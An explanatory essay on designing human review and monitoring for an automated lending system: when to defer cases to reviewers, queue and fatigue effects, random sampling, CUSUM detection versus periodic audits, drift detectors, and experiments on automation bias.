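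A badly calibrated score can still rank files well. If the lender doubled every score, the top 10,000 files would stay the same. Calibration matters when the lender compares the score with something else, such as the cost of a review or the accuracy of the reviewer.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well self-consistency, the agreement among a model's 20 answers to the same question, predicts accuracy in small language models. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement was a useful guide, though one model's high scores overstated its accuracy and its low scores understated it. On questions from medical exams, accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement unless all 20 answers matched. The researchers also tested a method that treated agreement as if it were the true probability of a correct answer when deciding which answers to send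 to an expert. On the medical questions, its avoidable losses were 20 to 65 times those of the best method that learned the real accuracies as it went. A lender that applies a risk score from one kind of loan to another could make the same mistake.

### Chow's rule

With calibrated probabilities, the lender can work out when a review is worth its cost. Chow set out the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *c* be the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, and *p* the probability that granting the loan is right. Then:

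```
p above 1 − c              grant
p below c                  refuse
p between c and 1 − c      send to a reviewer
```

If a review costs €10 and a wrong decision costs €400 on average, *c* is 0.025. The expected cost of leaving a decision unread is €400 times its chance of being wrong, which exceeds €10 when that chance is above 2.5 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. Decisions with a 0.1 percent or a 2 percent chance of error, for example, would both go unreviewed.

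The probability that a decision is wrong can be hard to know. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes exact knowledge of the probabilities as impossible in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that estimating them is especially difficult with deep neural networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and reviews. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of decision. If past reviews show that the score understates errors in refusals, the lender might send a refusal to a reviewer at a 1 percent estimated chance of error and a grant only at 3 percent.

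The simple version of the rule also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they correct only 70 percent, a €10 review saves less, and the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 3.6 percent. That adjustment assumes reviewers are equally good at every kind of file, which is probably untrue.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped the assumption in *Predict Responsibly*. Under their method, learning to defer, the software accounts for how well the human decision-maker performs on each kind of case before passing one on. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the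 person's error rate, or the harm from those errors, is the same on every case.

The argument made by Madras and colleagues also applies to bias. If reviewers treat one group of applicants more harshly than the software does, sending reviewers more of that group's files makes the bias worse. Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision-makers, including biased and inconsistent ones, because real data on such decisions were hard to obtain.

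Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that to minimize errors, the software should pass a case to an expert only when the expert is at least as likely to be right. If the software is right on 80 percent of files like the translator's, it should keep the file when reviewers are right on 75 percent of such files and pass it on when they are right on 90 percent. The comparison can also include the cost of the reviewers' time.

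Choosing cases for review by comparing a decision model with a separate model that predicts the reviewer's accuracy can fail, as Mozannar and Sontag show. In their example, a simple model must handle two groups of cases, one of which the expert already judges perfectly. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the first group to the expert and learn the other well. A lender that buys its credit model from a supplier cannot retrain it this way and would have to compare separate models instead.

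Either approach needs a record of reviewers' decisions and the correct answers. In these papers, the reviewer usually decides in place of the model, whereas the lender's reviewer sees the proposed refusal and may simply agree with it. The comparison should therefore use her accuracy when she can see the proposal, which may be lower because of automation bias.

### When there are more cases than reviewers can read

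A rule that is right about each case can still select more cases than the staff can review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases that need review, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, either some cases go unread or each gets less attention, and either way the chance of detecting an error falls.

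Saketos and colleagues vary the threshold with the length of the queue. In their model, a question arrives with a language model's answer, and the software either releases the answer or sends the question to an expert. When no questions are waiting and experts respond immediately, the rule is the same as Chow's. For example, if a review costs a quarter as much as an error, the software sends every question for which the answer's expected accuracy is below 75 percent. When experts are slower, each question sent to them also delays later ones, so the software adds the expected cost of that delay to the cost of the review. The threshold falls as the queue grows, and when the queue is full the software sends no more questions to the experts.

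Staffing therefore determines how bad a case must look before anyone reads it. In one simulation, the researchers raised the chance that the expert finished a waiting case in each round from 20 to 100 percent. The average accuracy below which a case went to the expert rose from 27 to 88 percent, and the share of correct final answers rose from 77 to 99 percent. Methods that did not account for the queue did badly when experts were slow. On the medical questions, at the slowest rate, the queue was full about half the time under these methods, and their avoidable losses were more than 200 times those of the best method that did account for it. The experts in these tests were always right, so a real team could at best match these accuracy figures.

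With a moving threshold, the translator's file might reach a reviewer on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Monday, even though her application is the same. The lender should at least record the threshold and the queue length in the audit trail, or nobody will be able to explain to her why no one read her file.

Reviewers also differ from one another and get tired. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns which cases each decision-maker handles well as they work, and limits each one's long-run workload. According to the paper, most earlier methods learned from evaluations completed beforehand.

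Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that existing methods treat a reviewer as equally accurate all day. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. Their method counts how many cases the reviewer has already had and keeps the day's total between set limits. On one set of images, the simulated reviewers began at 70 to 90 percent accuracy, improved briefly, then declined towards 40 to 50 percent, while the model stayed at 65 percent. The better choice for the same image therefore changed from the reviewer to the model during the session. The method generally beat its rivals at every division of work between person and model. But the researchers simulated the reviewers' fatigue, so the experiment shows the value of tracking fatigue only if real fatigue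 follows a similar curve.

### A comparison at equal effort

Whether targeted review works better than a checkpoint depends on how well the risk score works and how much reviewers improve with extra time. The figures in the example below are all invented, but real ones can be taken from trials such as those in breast screening.

Software makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. At a checkpoint, reviewers spend 30 seconds on each decision, or 833 hours in all, and catch 20 percent of the errors. Under targeted review, they spend the same hours on the 10,000 decisions with the highest risk scores, at five minutes each, and catch 70 percent of the errors in that group.

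| | Checkpoint | Targeted, good score | Targeted, weak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions read | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Errors among those read | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 840 | 280 |

With the good score, 60 percent of all errors fall in the top tenth of files, and targeted review corrects more than twice as many errors as the checkpoint. With the weak score, only 20 percent fall in the top tenth. That is twice the share expected from picking files at random, but the lender would correct more errors by having hurried reviewers look at every file.

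The break-even point follows from the inequality given earlier for the lender. Targeting catches more errors than the checkpoint only if the share of errors that the score selects exceeds the checkpoint's catch rate divided by *t*, the catch rate among the selected files. Here the break-even share is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29 percent, regardless of the total number of errors.

The result is just as sensitive to the reviewers' catch rate. If five minutes raised it only to 40 percent, the score would have to select half of all errors to break even. The lender must measure *t* on files that the score selected, because those files may be unusually hard. Reviewers who take the time to look will notice a missing payslip, but they may still be unsure about a borderline case after an hour.

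The lender can also change how many files it selects. If the top 20,000 files contain 75 percent of the errors and reviewers with 2.5 minutes per file catch half of those, they would correct 750 errors, fewer than the 840 they correct by reading 10,000 files. With different figures, the wider selection could correct more errors.

Reviewers can also change the result by wrongly reversing correct decisions. At the checkpoint they review 98,000 correct decisions. If they wrongly reverse one in 500, they create 196 new errors, and the net gain falls from 400 to 204. With the weak score they review only 9,600 correct decisions. Even if longer reading led them to wrongly reverse one in 100, they would create 96 errors, for a net gain of 184, only 20 less than the checkpoint's. When errors differ greatly in harm, the lender should run the same calculation with euros of harm instead of the number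 of errors.

### Why some low-scored files need a reader

A score that selects 60 percent of errors this spring may select 20 percent next spring because the applicants or the application forms have changed. Reviewers would notice they were finding fewer errors, but they could not tell whether the software was making fewer errors or the score was missing more of them.

If the probabilities were exact, the lender could calculate how many unflagged files were wrong without reading them. If it left 10,000 files unread and each had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 100 would be wrong. Chow showed that the error rate of an ideal system follows from how many cases it rejects at each threshold. But a score that has stopped working gives the wrong probabilities, and an estimate calculated from them will be wrong too. The lender needs evidence that does not depend on the score, which it can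 get by having people read a random sample of unflagged files.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews go to a random sample of unflagged files. With the good score, about 0.9 percent of unflagged decisions are wrong, so the sample will contain about nine errors. If the reviewers find all nine, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7 percent, or about 370 to 1,550 errors in the 91,000 files outside the flagged group. This estimate is rough. At the usual five minutes a file, reviewers would probably find only six of the nine errors, so the sampled files should get a slower reading or a second reader.

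The estimate is rough, but it can still show whether targeting is worthwhile, which is the most important question. If the 1,200 errors among the flagged files are taken as known, the interval implies that the score selects between 43 and 76 percent of all errors, well above the break-even 29 percent. With the weak score, the sample would contain about 18 errors and the share would lie between 13 and 29 percent, so the lender would have good reason to doubt that targeting was worthwhile.

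Reviewing the sample leaves 1,000 flagged files unread. These files have the lowest scores in the flagged group, so they contain at most about 120 errors, of which reviewers would have corrected 84. They will correct about six in the sample instead. Over a year, the sample would contain more than 100 errors, enough to reduce the estimate's margin of error to about a fifth either way, but an annual average can hide a fault that began in November.

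The lender can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some groups more heavily. If it reads one in 20 unflagged files from self-employed applicants and one in 200 from everyone else, each error found in a self-employed file counts as 20 in the estimate, and each error found elsewhere counts as 200. This works only if every file has some chance of selection and the audit trail records that chance. Mixing the sampled files with the flagged ones and hiding the scores helps keep reviewers from hurrying through files they expect to be fine.

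### Selective labels and feedback

To improve the score, the lender retrains it on errors that reviewers found, but reviewers find errors only in the cases they check. Statisticians call labels selective when the decision process also determines which cases have a known answer. In lending, refused loans also lack a known answer, because the lender cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid.

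In experiments by Saketos and colleagues, software learned the accuracy of each level of agreement only from questions it sent to an expert. One version estimated accuracy as the average so far. If the first few answers at some level happened to be right, it stopped sending questions from that level and so never corrected its overestimate. Across 100 runs with the same model and mathematics problems, this version sent between 15 and 31 percent of questions to the expert, and its avoidable loss ranged from 11 to 10,658 units. Runs that sent fewer questions tended to have higher losses.

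The researchers' own method uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the results so far. For a run of 100,000 questions, their formula gives an accuracy of about 15 percent after nine correct answers out of ten, and about 84 percent after 900 out of 1,000. The software therefore keeps sending questions from levels with few results for human review, though it sends fewer when the queue is long. A lender using the same approach would treat a new type of loan as risky until reviewers had read a few hundred files, even if the first ten turned out well.

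Retraining can also concentrate attention on particular people. Suppose a city's northern and southern districts each send the lender 50,000 applications, and the software gets 2 percent wrong in both. By accident, the score sends reviewers 6,000 northern files and 4,000 southern ones. Reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors in the files they read, so they find 84 in the north and 56 in the south. If the lender then retrains the score and treats every unread decision as correct, the north will appear to have 50 percent more errors than the south. The new score might send 8,000 northern files and 2,000 southern ones, and reviewers would find 112 errors and 28. The north would then appear to have four times as many errors as the south, although nothing about the applicants has changed.

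The error rate per file read would have been 1.4 percent in both districts and both months. In practice, the score also selects unusual files within each district, so that rate can mislead too. Only the random sample avoids this problem. Selection matters more when it harms people itself, through delays, demands for documents or suspicion. This happened in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where a risk model helped choose which parents officials would investigate.

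### Errors that look safe

Critics can object that targeted review is bound to miss the worst errors. If the score measures the model's uncertainty, reviewers see the uncertain cases but never those in which the model is wrong with high confidence, which most need human review. Madras and colleagues refer to earlier research on how difficult it is for a model to learn where its predictions are unreliable, particularly for rare cases.

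When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of two models that Saketos and colleagues tested was right 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A system that released every unanimous answer would have been wrong in about a fifth to a third of those cases. A designer who measures this accuracy learns that unanimity is unreliable, but not which unanimous answers are wrong. These were small models, and a stronger one might make fewer such errors, but agreement among repeated answers can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

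The objection is weaker against a score that uses information the model lacks. The credit model gave the translator a clear refusal, but the comparison of her two income figures still raised an alarm. With any score, though, nobody reviews the cases at the low end. Chow's rule leaves some errors there by design, because finding them would prevent too little harm to justify the extra review. This is easier to defend when the errors are scattered than when they all fall on freelancers with foreign clients.

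A random sample gives every unflagged file a small chance of human review. It works well for estimating common errors but catches rare ones only occasionally. Reading 1,000 of 91,000 files exposes about 1 percent of the errors among them. If the statement reader misreads one bank's format in 50 unflagged files a month, the sample is more likely than not to contain none of them. When a reviewer does find one, the lender can search the audit trail for every file from that bank and write a rule to hold new ones.

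A second score can help if it misses different errors. Suppose its top tenth of files also contains 60 percent of the errors, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first score. Together the two would select 84 percent of the errors, but they would also select about 18,500 files, leaving 2.7 minutes for each in the same 833 hours. To match the 840 corrections from a single score, reviewers working at that speed would have to catch half the errors in the files they see. Independence is also hard to achieve. Two scores that both rely on an income of €1,900 will probably both give the refusal a low risk, even if different companies built them. A useful second score would draw on another source, such as tax records.

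Appeals draw on the best such source, since the translator knows what she earns. A successful appeal on an unflagged file is direct evidence that the score missed an error, and the lender should record it as such. But appeals are also selective labels, since many wronged applicants never complain and someone who receives a loan she can't afford has no reason to appeal at the time. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors.

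Sampling and appeals work better together, because people may appeal errors that are too rare for the sample to catch, and the sample may catch common errors that nobody appeals. Rare errors will still escape if no risk score flags them and the people affected don't notice them. A reviewer at a checkpoint would at least have opened the file, though in 30 seconds she would probably have missed the error too.

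## How fast monitoring detects a fault, compared with a periodic audit

The reviewers' random sample gives the lender a running estimate of how often its software is wrong. If that rate rises, a reviewer who checks a few files a day starts gathering evidence of the change immediately, but slowly. A quarterly auditor may not look for three months, but then sees hundreds of files together. Participants at the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were still asking how often to monitor and how monitoring differs from an audit.

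### What the lender can watch

| What the lender watches | When it arrives | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A bank changes its statement format | Similar applicants start to default more often |
| Decisions | At once | Refusals jump | Wrong refusals and wrong grants rise together |
| Overrides | Hours or days | Reviewers reverse more refusals | Reviewers accept a wrong proposal |
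| Complaints and appeals | Weeks | The software misreads incomes | Applicants who never complain |
| Repayments | Six months or more | The lender grants too many bad loans | Wrongful refusals |

The earliest signals are the weakest evidence about accuracy. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for sales-forecasting software, treats a change in the inputs only as a reason to investigate. Such a change does not prove that the forecasts have got worse, and they can also get worse while the inputs stay steady.

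*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an input alarm at the Israeli health organisation Clalit, which used a model to predict which patients were likely to need hospital care so that nurses could follow them up first. After March 2023, laboratories measured one blood enzyme with a new test kit, and by the middle of the year Clalit's monitoring had detected a shift in the readings. The researchers then ran the model with and without a correction. After 18 months, the uncorrected readings would have moved the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10 percent of patients, and by more than one point for about 1 percent. The alarm was correct, but the researchers needed this separate calculation to learn that the fault hardly mattered for most patients.

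In the comparison below, the auditor and the daily team avoid the wait for repayments by reading a sample of files.

### The cumulative sum test

The standard method for the daily team's task is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each checked case raises or lowers a running total of the evidence that a fault has begun. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good results cannot offset later evidence of a fault. When the total reaches a threshold, the test raises an alarm.

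Suppose the software normally gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, and the lender wants to know if the rate doubles. A wrong decision is twice as likely at a 4 percent error rate as at 2 percent, so each one adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, to a running total. A right decision is slightly less likely (96 percent against 98), so each one subtracts 0.02.

```
Case   Finding   Evidence   Running total
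1      right     -0.02      0.00 (reset)
2      wrong     +0.69      0.69
3      right     -0.02      0.67
4      right     -0.02      0.65
5      right     -0.02      0.63
6      wrong     +0.69      1.32
```

About 34 right decisions cancel one wrong one in the running total. At a 2 percent error rate, there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 4 percent there are only 24, so the total rises.

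The false alarm rate is how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A higher threshold lowers this rate but lengthens the detection delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it, so the tradeoff is favorable. In the lender's case, halving the number of false alarms adds about 87 cases to the delay.

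Two standard approximations give the averages:

```
cases between false alarms = (e^h - h - 1) / I0
cases until detection      = (e^-h + h - 1) / I1
```

Here *h* is the threshold. *I0* is the average evidence per case against a fault when there is none, and *I1* is the average evidence per case for a fault when there is one. For a rise from 2 to 4 percent, *I0* is 0.0063 and *I1* is 0.0079.

The formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold when the alarm comes. For a related test, *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) found that ignoring overshoot could make the estimated time between false alarms much too short. A lender should therefore use simulation to check its threshold. The formulas also assume that the lender has tuned the test to the exact size of the fault, which it cannot know in advance.

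### The same effort, spent daily or quarterly

In this invented example, an auditor checks 900 of the latest decisions on one day each quarter, while a monitoring team checks 10 decisions a day, so both check 900 every 90 days. Both also accept about one false alarm per 18,000 decisions checked, or about one every five years.

The auditor's target is one false alarm in 20 audits. She expects 18 errors among 900 files, and she comes closest to that target by raising an alarm at 26 or more errors.

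| Error rate rises from 2% to | Monitoring threshold | Cases monitoring needs | Monitoring delay | Audit delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.79 | 479 | 48 days | 48 days |
| 10% | 6.84 | 69 | 7 days | 45 days |

With quarterly audits, a fault that starts at a random time continues for 45 days on average before the next audit. The auditor almost always notices an error rate of 10 percent. At 4 percent, she misses about one fault in 30 at the first audit and can't catch it until the next quarter's, which adds three days to the average.

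For the same effort, continuous monitoring detects large faults much sooner than a periodic audit, but small faults hardly any sooner. Telling a 4 percent error rate from an unlucky run at 2 percent takes several hundred checks, or about seven weeks at 10 a day. The auditor waits about as long, but then has 900 checks at once. A 10 percent error rate shows up within 70 checks, which the daily team completes in a week. At 100,000 applications a month, the 10 percent rate causes about 270 more wrong decisions a day than the 2 percent rate, so monitoring prevents about 10,000 wrong decisions if the lender repairs the software as soon as the alarm comes.

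Part of that gain comes from looking more often. An auditor who checked 300 files a month instead of 900 a quarter would find the larger fault in about 15 days. The example also favors the auditor, because all her files come from the day of the audit. If she drew them from the whole quarter and the smaller fault had begun halfway through, half of them would predate it. She would then expect 27 errors and would miss the fault about two times in five.

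By the same kind of approximation, a test tuned to a rise to 4 percent would find the larger fault in about nine days, only two days later than a test tuned to that fault. A test tuned to a rise to 10 percent would take about 76 days to find the smaller fault, because its total still tends to fall when the rate is 4 percent. The lender should therefore tune the test to the smallest fault it cares about.

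All these delays are averages. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that, when the threshold is high, the time to a false alarm is distributed nearly like the wait for a random event that has a constant chance of happening at any moment. A lender that averages one false alarm every five years therefore has about an 18 percent chance of one in the first year.

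The comparison counts files that people read. A program can count refusals or blank fields in every application at almost no cost, so the lender saves nothing by waiting for an audit to check them.

### When outcomes arrive late

Suppose the lender counts a decision as wrong only when a borrower has missed payments, which it learns after six months. Monitoring then detects the larger fault after about 187 days, and the audit after about 225. Monitoring is still 38 days faster, but its delay is now only 17 percent shorter than the audit's, compared with 85 percent before. The lender will have decided more than 600,000 applications before either method detects the fault.

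Monitoring the inputs in the meantime may not reveal the fault. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built an artificial population from a survey of mental health among technology workers, and a model that predicted who would seek treatment. They then gradually weakened the link between treatment and whether a condition interfered with someone's work. Precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but three kinds of input monitor gave no reliable warning. This is partly because the researchers changed that link and left the inputs alone, so the result shows that such faults can escape input monitoring, but not that they are common.

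Lafrance and colleagues also tested a detector that compared predictions with outcomes. It first raised an alarm at step 6 of 20 when outcomes were available immediately, and at step 10 when they arrived a week late. It raised no alarm when they arrived a month late, but the simulation covered only about 33 days, so the detector had received almost no outcomes by the end. A longer run might well have produced an alarm, roughly a month after the one raised with immediate outcomes.

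### Many measures and small groups

A lender will want to watch more than one number. If it runs 100 tests, each with one false alarm every five years, it will investigate about 20 false alarms a year. To return to one every five years overall, it has to make false alarms 100 times rarer on each test. Finding the larger fault then takes 12 days instead of seven, which is tolerable, but finding the smaller one takes about 105 days instead of 48. The auditor has the same problem, and if she tightens her limit to match, she needs about 92 days to find the smaller fault and still 45 to find the larger one.

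One of Lafrance and colleagues' monitors tracked 22 inputs and raised an alert whenever any of them crossed a fixed limit. It raised alerts at 14 of 21 readings, starting before precision had fallen. The researchers attribute these alerts to chance.

Small samples make false alarms more common. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring that sorts an input's values into bands and compares the share in each band with the past. Singh drew 30 daily batches from unchanged census data on incomes. With 50 cases a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days, and with 100 a day, on 29. With 200 a day, false alarms averaged fewer than two in the month, and with 300 or more there were none. The simulation was small and used one dataset. The paper is also inconsistent, because Singh writes that a correction for multiple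 tests greatly reduced the false alarms of other methods, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it. Still, a lender that applies the usual limit to a group with 50 applications a day should expect frequent false alarms.

Yet the lender may most need to look at small groups. Suppose freelancers with foreign clients, like the translator, make up 5 percent of applicants, and the error rate among them rises from 2 to 10 percent. The overall rate rises only to 2.4 percent. Daily monitoring of the overall rate would take about a year to detect this rise, and the audit would take slightly longer.

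Watching the group separately is quicker, but only one of every 20 checked files belongs to it, so monitoring still takes about 70 days if the lender keeps the limit of one false alarm in five years. The auditor checks 45 of the group's files each quarter and takes about 62 days to detect the fault if she raises an alarm at three errors, or 89 if she waits for four. The fault is large for the people it affects, but so few of their files are checked that it is as hard to detect as a small one, and continuous monitoring again has no clear advantage. If the team devoted half of its daily checks to this group, it would find the fault in about 12 days, whereas a quarterly audit would still take 45, but someone would have to think of freelancers with foreign clients beforehand.

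*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same choice for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The hospital can check average accuracy, accuracy in groups it names in advance, or whether predictions are too extreme for any group. The last check is the strictest and the most sensitive to change, but it may raise an alarm over a very small group, and the hospital might not know whether the model had got worse or had always been wrong about those patients.

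### How well alarms match a real loss of accuracy

The lender's calculation assumes a sudden change of known size. In tests on data streams, the performance of drift detectors depends heavily on the kind of change and on the model. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, the cumulative sum test missed 30, 40 or 60 percent of them, depending on which of three models' errors it monitored. Its average delay ranged from about 840 to 2,860 cases.

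These delays can mislead because they are usually measured only on the changes that the detector found. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore advises reading them together with the share of changes detected. Among the nine combinations of detector and model that Iovine and colleagues tried on that stream, the one with the shortest delay, 358 cases, also missed the most changes, 80 percent. A lender that bought a detector for its short delay might get one that finds only the obvious faults.

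Detectors set to avoid false alarms can miss real changes. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several established detectors so that they raised no alarms on unchanging data. Two raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third, derived from Page's test, avoided them only at a threshold where it missed every change in one standard set of streams, and a fourth missed 60 percent. The detectors that passed still raised alarms when the mix of cases changed but the rule linking inputs to outcomes did not, so their users would have retrained a model for no reason. The paper's own detector made no mistakes on the same streams, which is encouraging, but the streams were artificial and an independent test would be more convincing.

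*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) tested more directly whether alarms came when a model needed retraining. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of real needs that led to an alarm, and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. On one set of wireless data, the best of the established detectors scored 0.70 and the others between 0.49 and 0.63. Two new detectors that did not need the true outcomes scored 0.94 and 0.88, with no false alarms. Again, the designers of the new detectors also ran the test. The result suggests that monitoring without outcomes can work in some settings, although Lafrance and colleagues engineered a case where it failed. Neither result shows how well it would work for loans.

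Even a correct alarm may not identify the cause of a fault. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a cumulative sum test for software that grades the notes another AI system writes for doctors. The test tracks how often clinicians disagree with the grades in random audits. A rise in disagreement could mean that the grading software has changed, but the note-writing system or the patients may have changed instead. Similarly, if the lender's reviewers start to overrule more refusals, the credit model may be getting worse, or the score may be selecting harder files for review. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) observes that monitoring rarely explains why a particular clinical failure occurred, and recommends that hospitals reconstruct individual cases, as surgeons do when they meet to discuss deaths and complications. The lender can use its audit trail to do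 the same. The need to find the cause also narrows the gap between the two methods, because an auditor who already has 900 files can start looking for it on the day she finds the fault.

### Decisions that change the outcomes they predict

Acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, and a doctor therefore arranges an early follow-up that keeps the patient well, the record shows a predicted readmission that did not happen. Feng and colleagues note that the model's warnings will then seem less reliable than they are, and its predictions of no readmission more reliable. A monitor that doesn't correct for this may raise false alarms or miss real faults. An auditor who uses the same records will make the same mistake, no matter how many she reads.

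One remedy is to use only patients who received the usual care, since the prediction did not alter their outcomes. But most of them had low predicted risks, so their average outcome is a poor guide to the high-risk patients, who matter most. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, suggest comparing outcomes with predictions among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. They prove that this gives valid results if either the recorded information accounts for the link between who was treated and who would have fallen ill, or any remaining bias stays constant over time.

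One study applied its version of the cumulative sum test to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The test raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the calculator was left unchanged, but continual retraining kept the predicted risks in line with what happened. Retraining and monitoring must use separate data, or the past outcomes that shaped the new model will also distort the test of it.

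The simulations also covered doctors who trust a model too much. If they treat nearly everyone it marks as high-risk, very few untreated high-risk patients remain, and a fault in those predictions can take longer to find. The problem is more extreme for the lender, which has no repayment records for applicants above its 20 percent limit.

Random assignment would remove the problem, and Feng and colleagues list it among a hospital's options. The lender could grant small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants just above its limit and see how many repay. Some would default, and the lender could treat those losses as the price of the information, but defaulting would also harm the borrowers.

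## Experiments on reviewers and on people under continuous monitoring

The lender's calculations so far have used invented catch rates of 20 percent for hurried reviewers and 70 percent for unhurried ones. Experimenters can measure actual catch rates because they plant the errors and know which answers are right.

### How many planted errors people catch

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right.

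Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent.

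Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. A firm could reasonably install such an aid, but it should not count on the operator to catch the aid's failures. The missed events also suggest a risk in targeted review. If the lender's screen highlights a mismatch in income, the reviewer may be less likely to notice an unhighlighted mistake in the same file.

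Professionals also follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category based on how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
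|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right and a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the latter cases wrong. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so they don't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the researchers simulated the AI system, and cautions against applying the percentages to practice.

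A later experiment suggests how the errors arise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If that is the usual mechanism, a wrong suggestion does its harm before readers start to weigh the evidence, by keeping them from looking at it properly.

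In an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both systems' advice about equally often, in 55 percent of cases according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference summary. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the first system. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

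These professionals departed from the advice in almost half of cases, so they weren't rubber-stamping it, but they departed from fair and unfair advice alike. One would expect this if discrimination rarely shows in a single file. A high override rate at the lender's checkpoint would therefore not prove that reviewers were overriding the right decisions.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations of AI output may make it more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Like Green, they warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. More effort on verification does reduce the bias. Because the review selected studies about automation bias or over-reliance,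 it is better evidence of what makes the problem worse than of how common it is.

### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having if she corrects more decisions than she spoils. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

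On average, combinations of a person and an AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a lender does when granting or refusing a loan. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the software, much as a reviewer does at a checkpoint.

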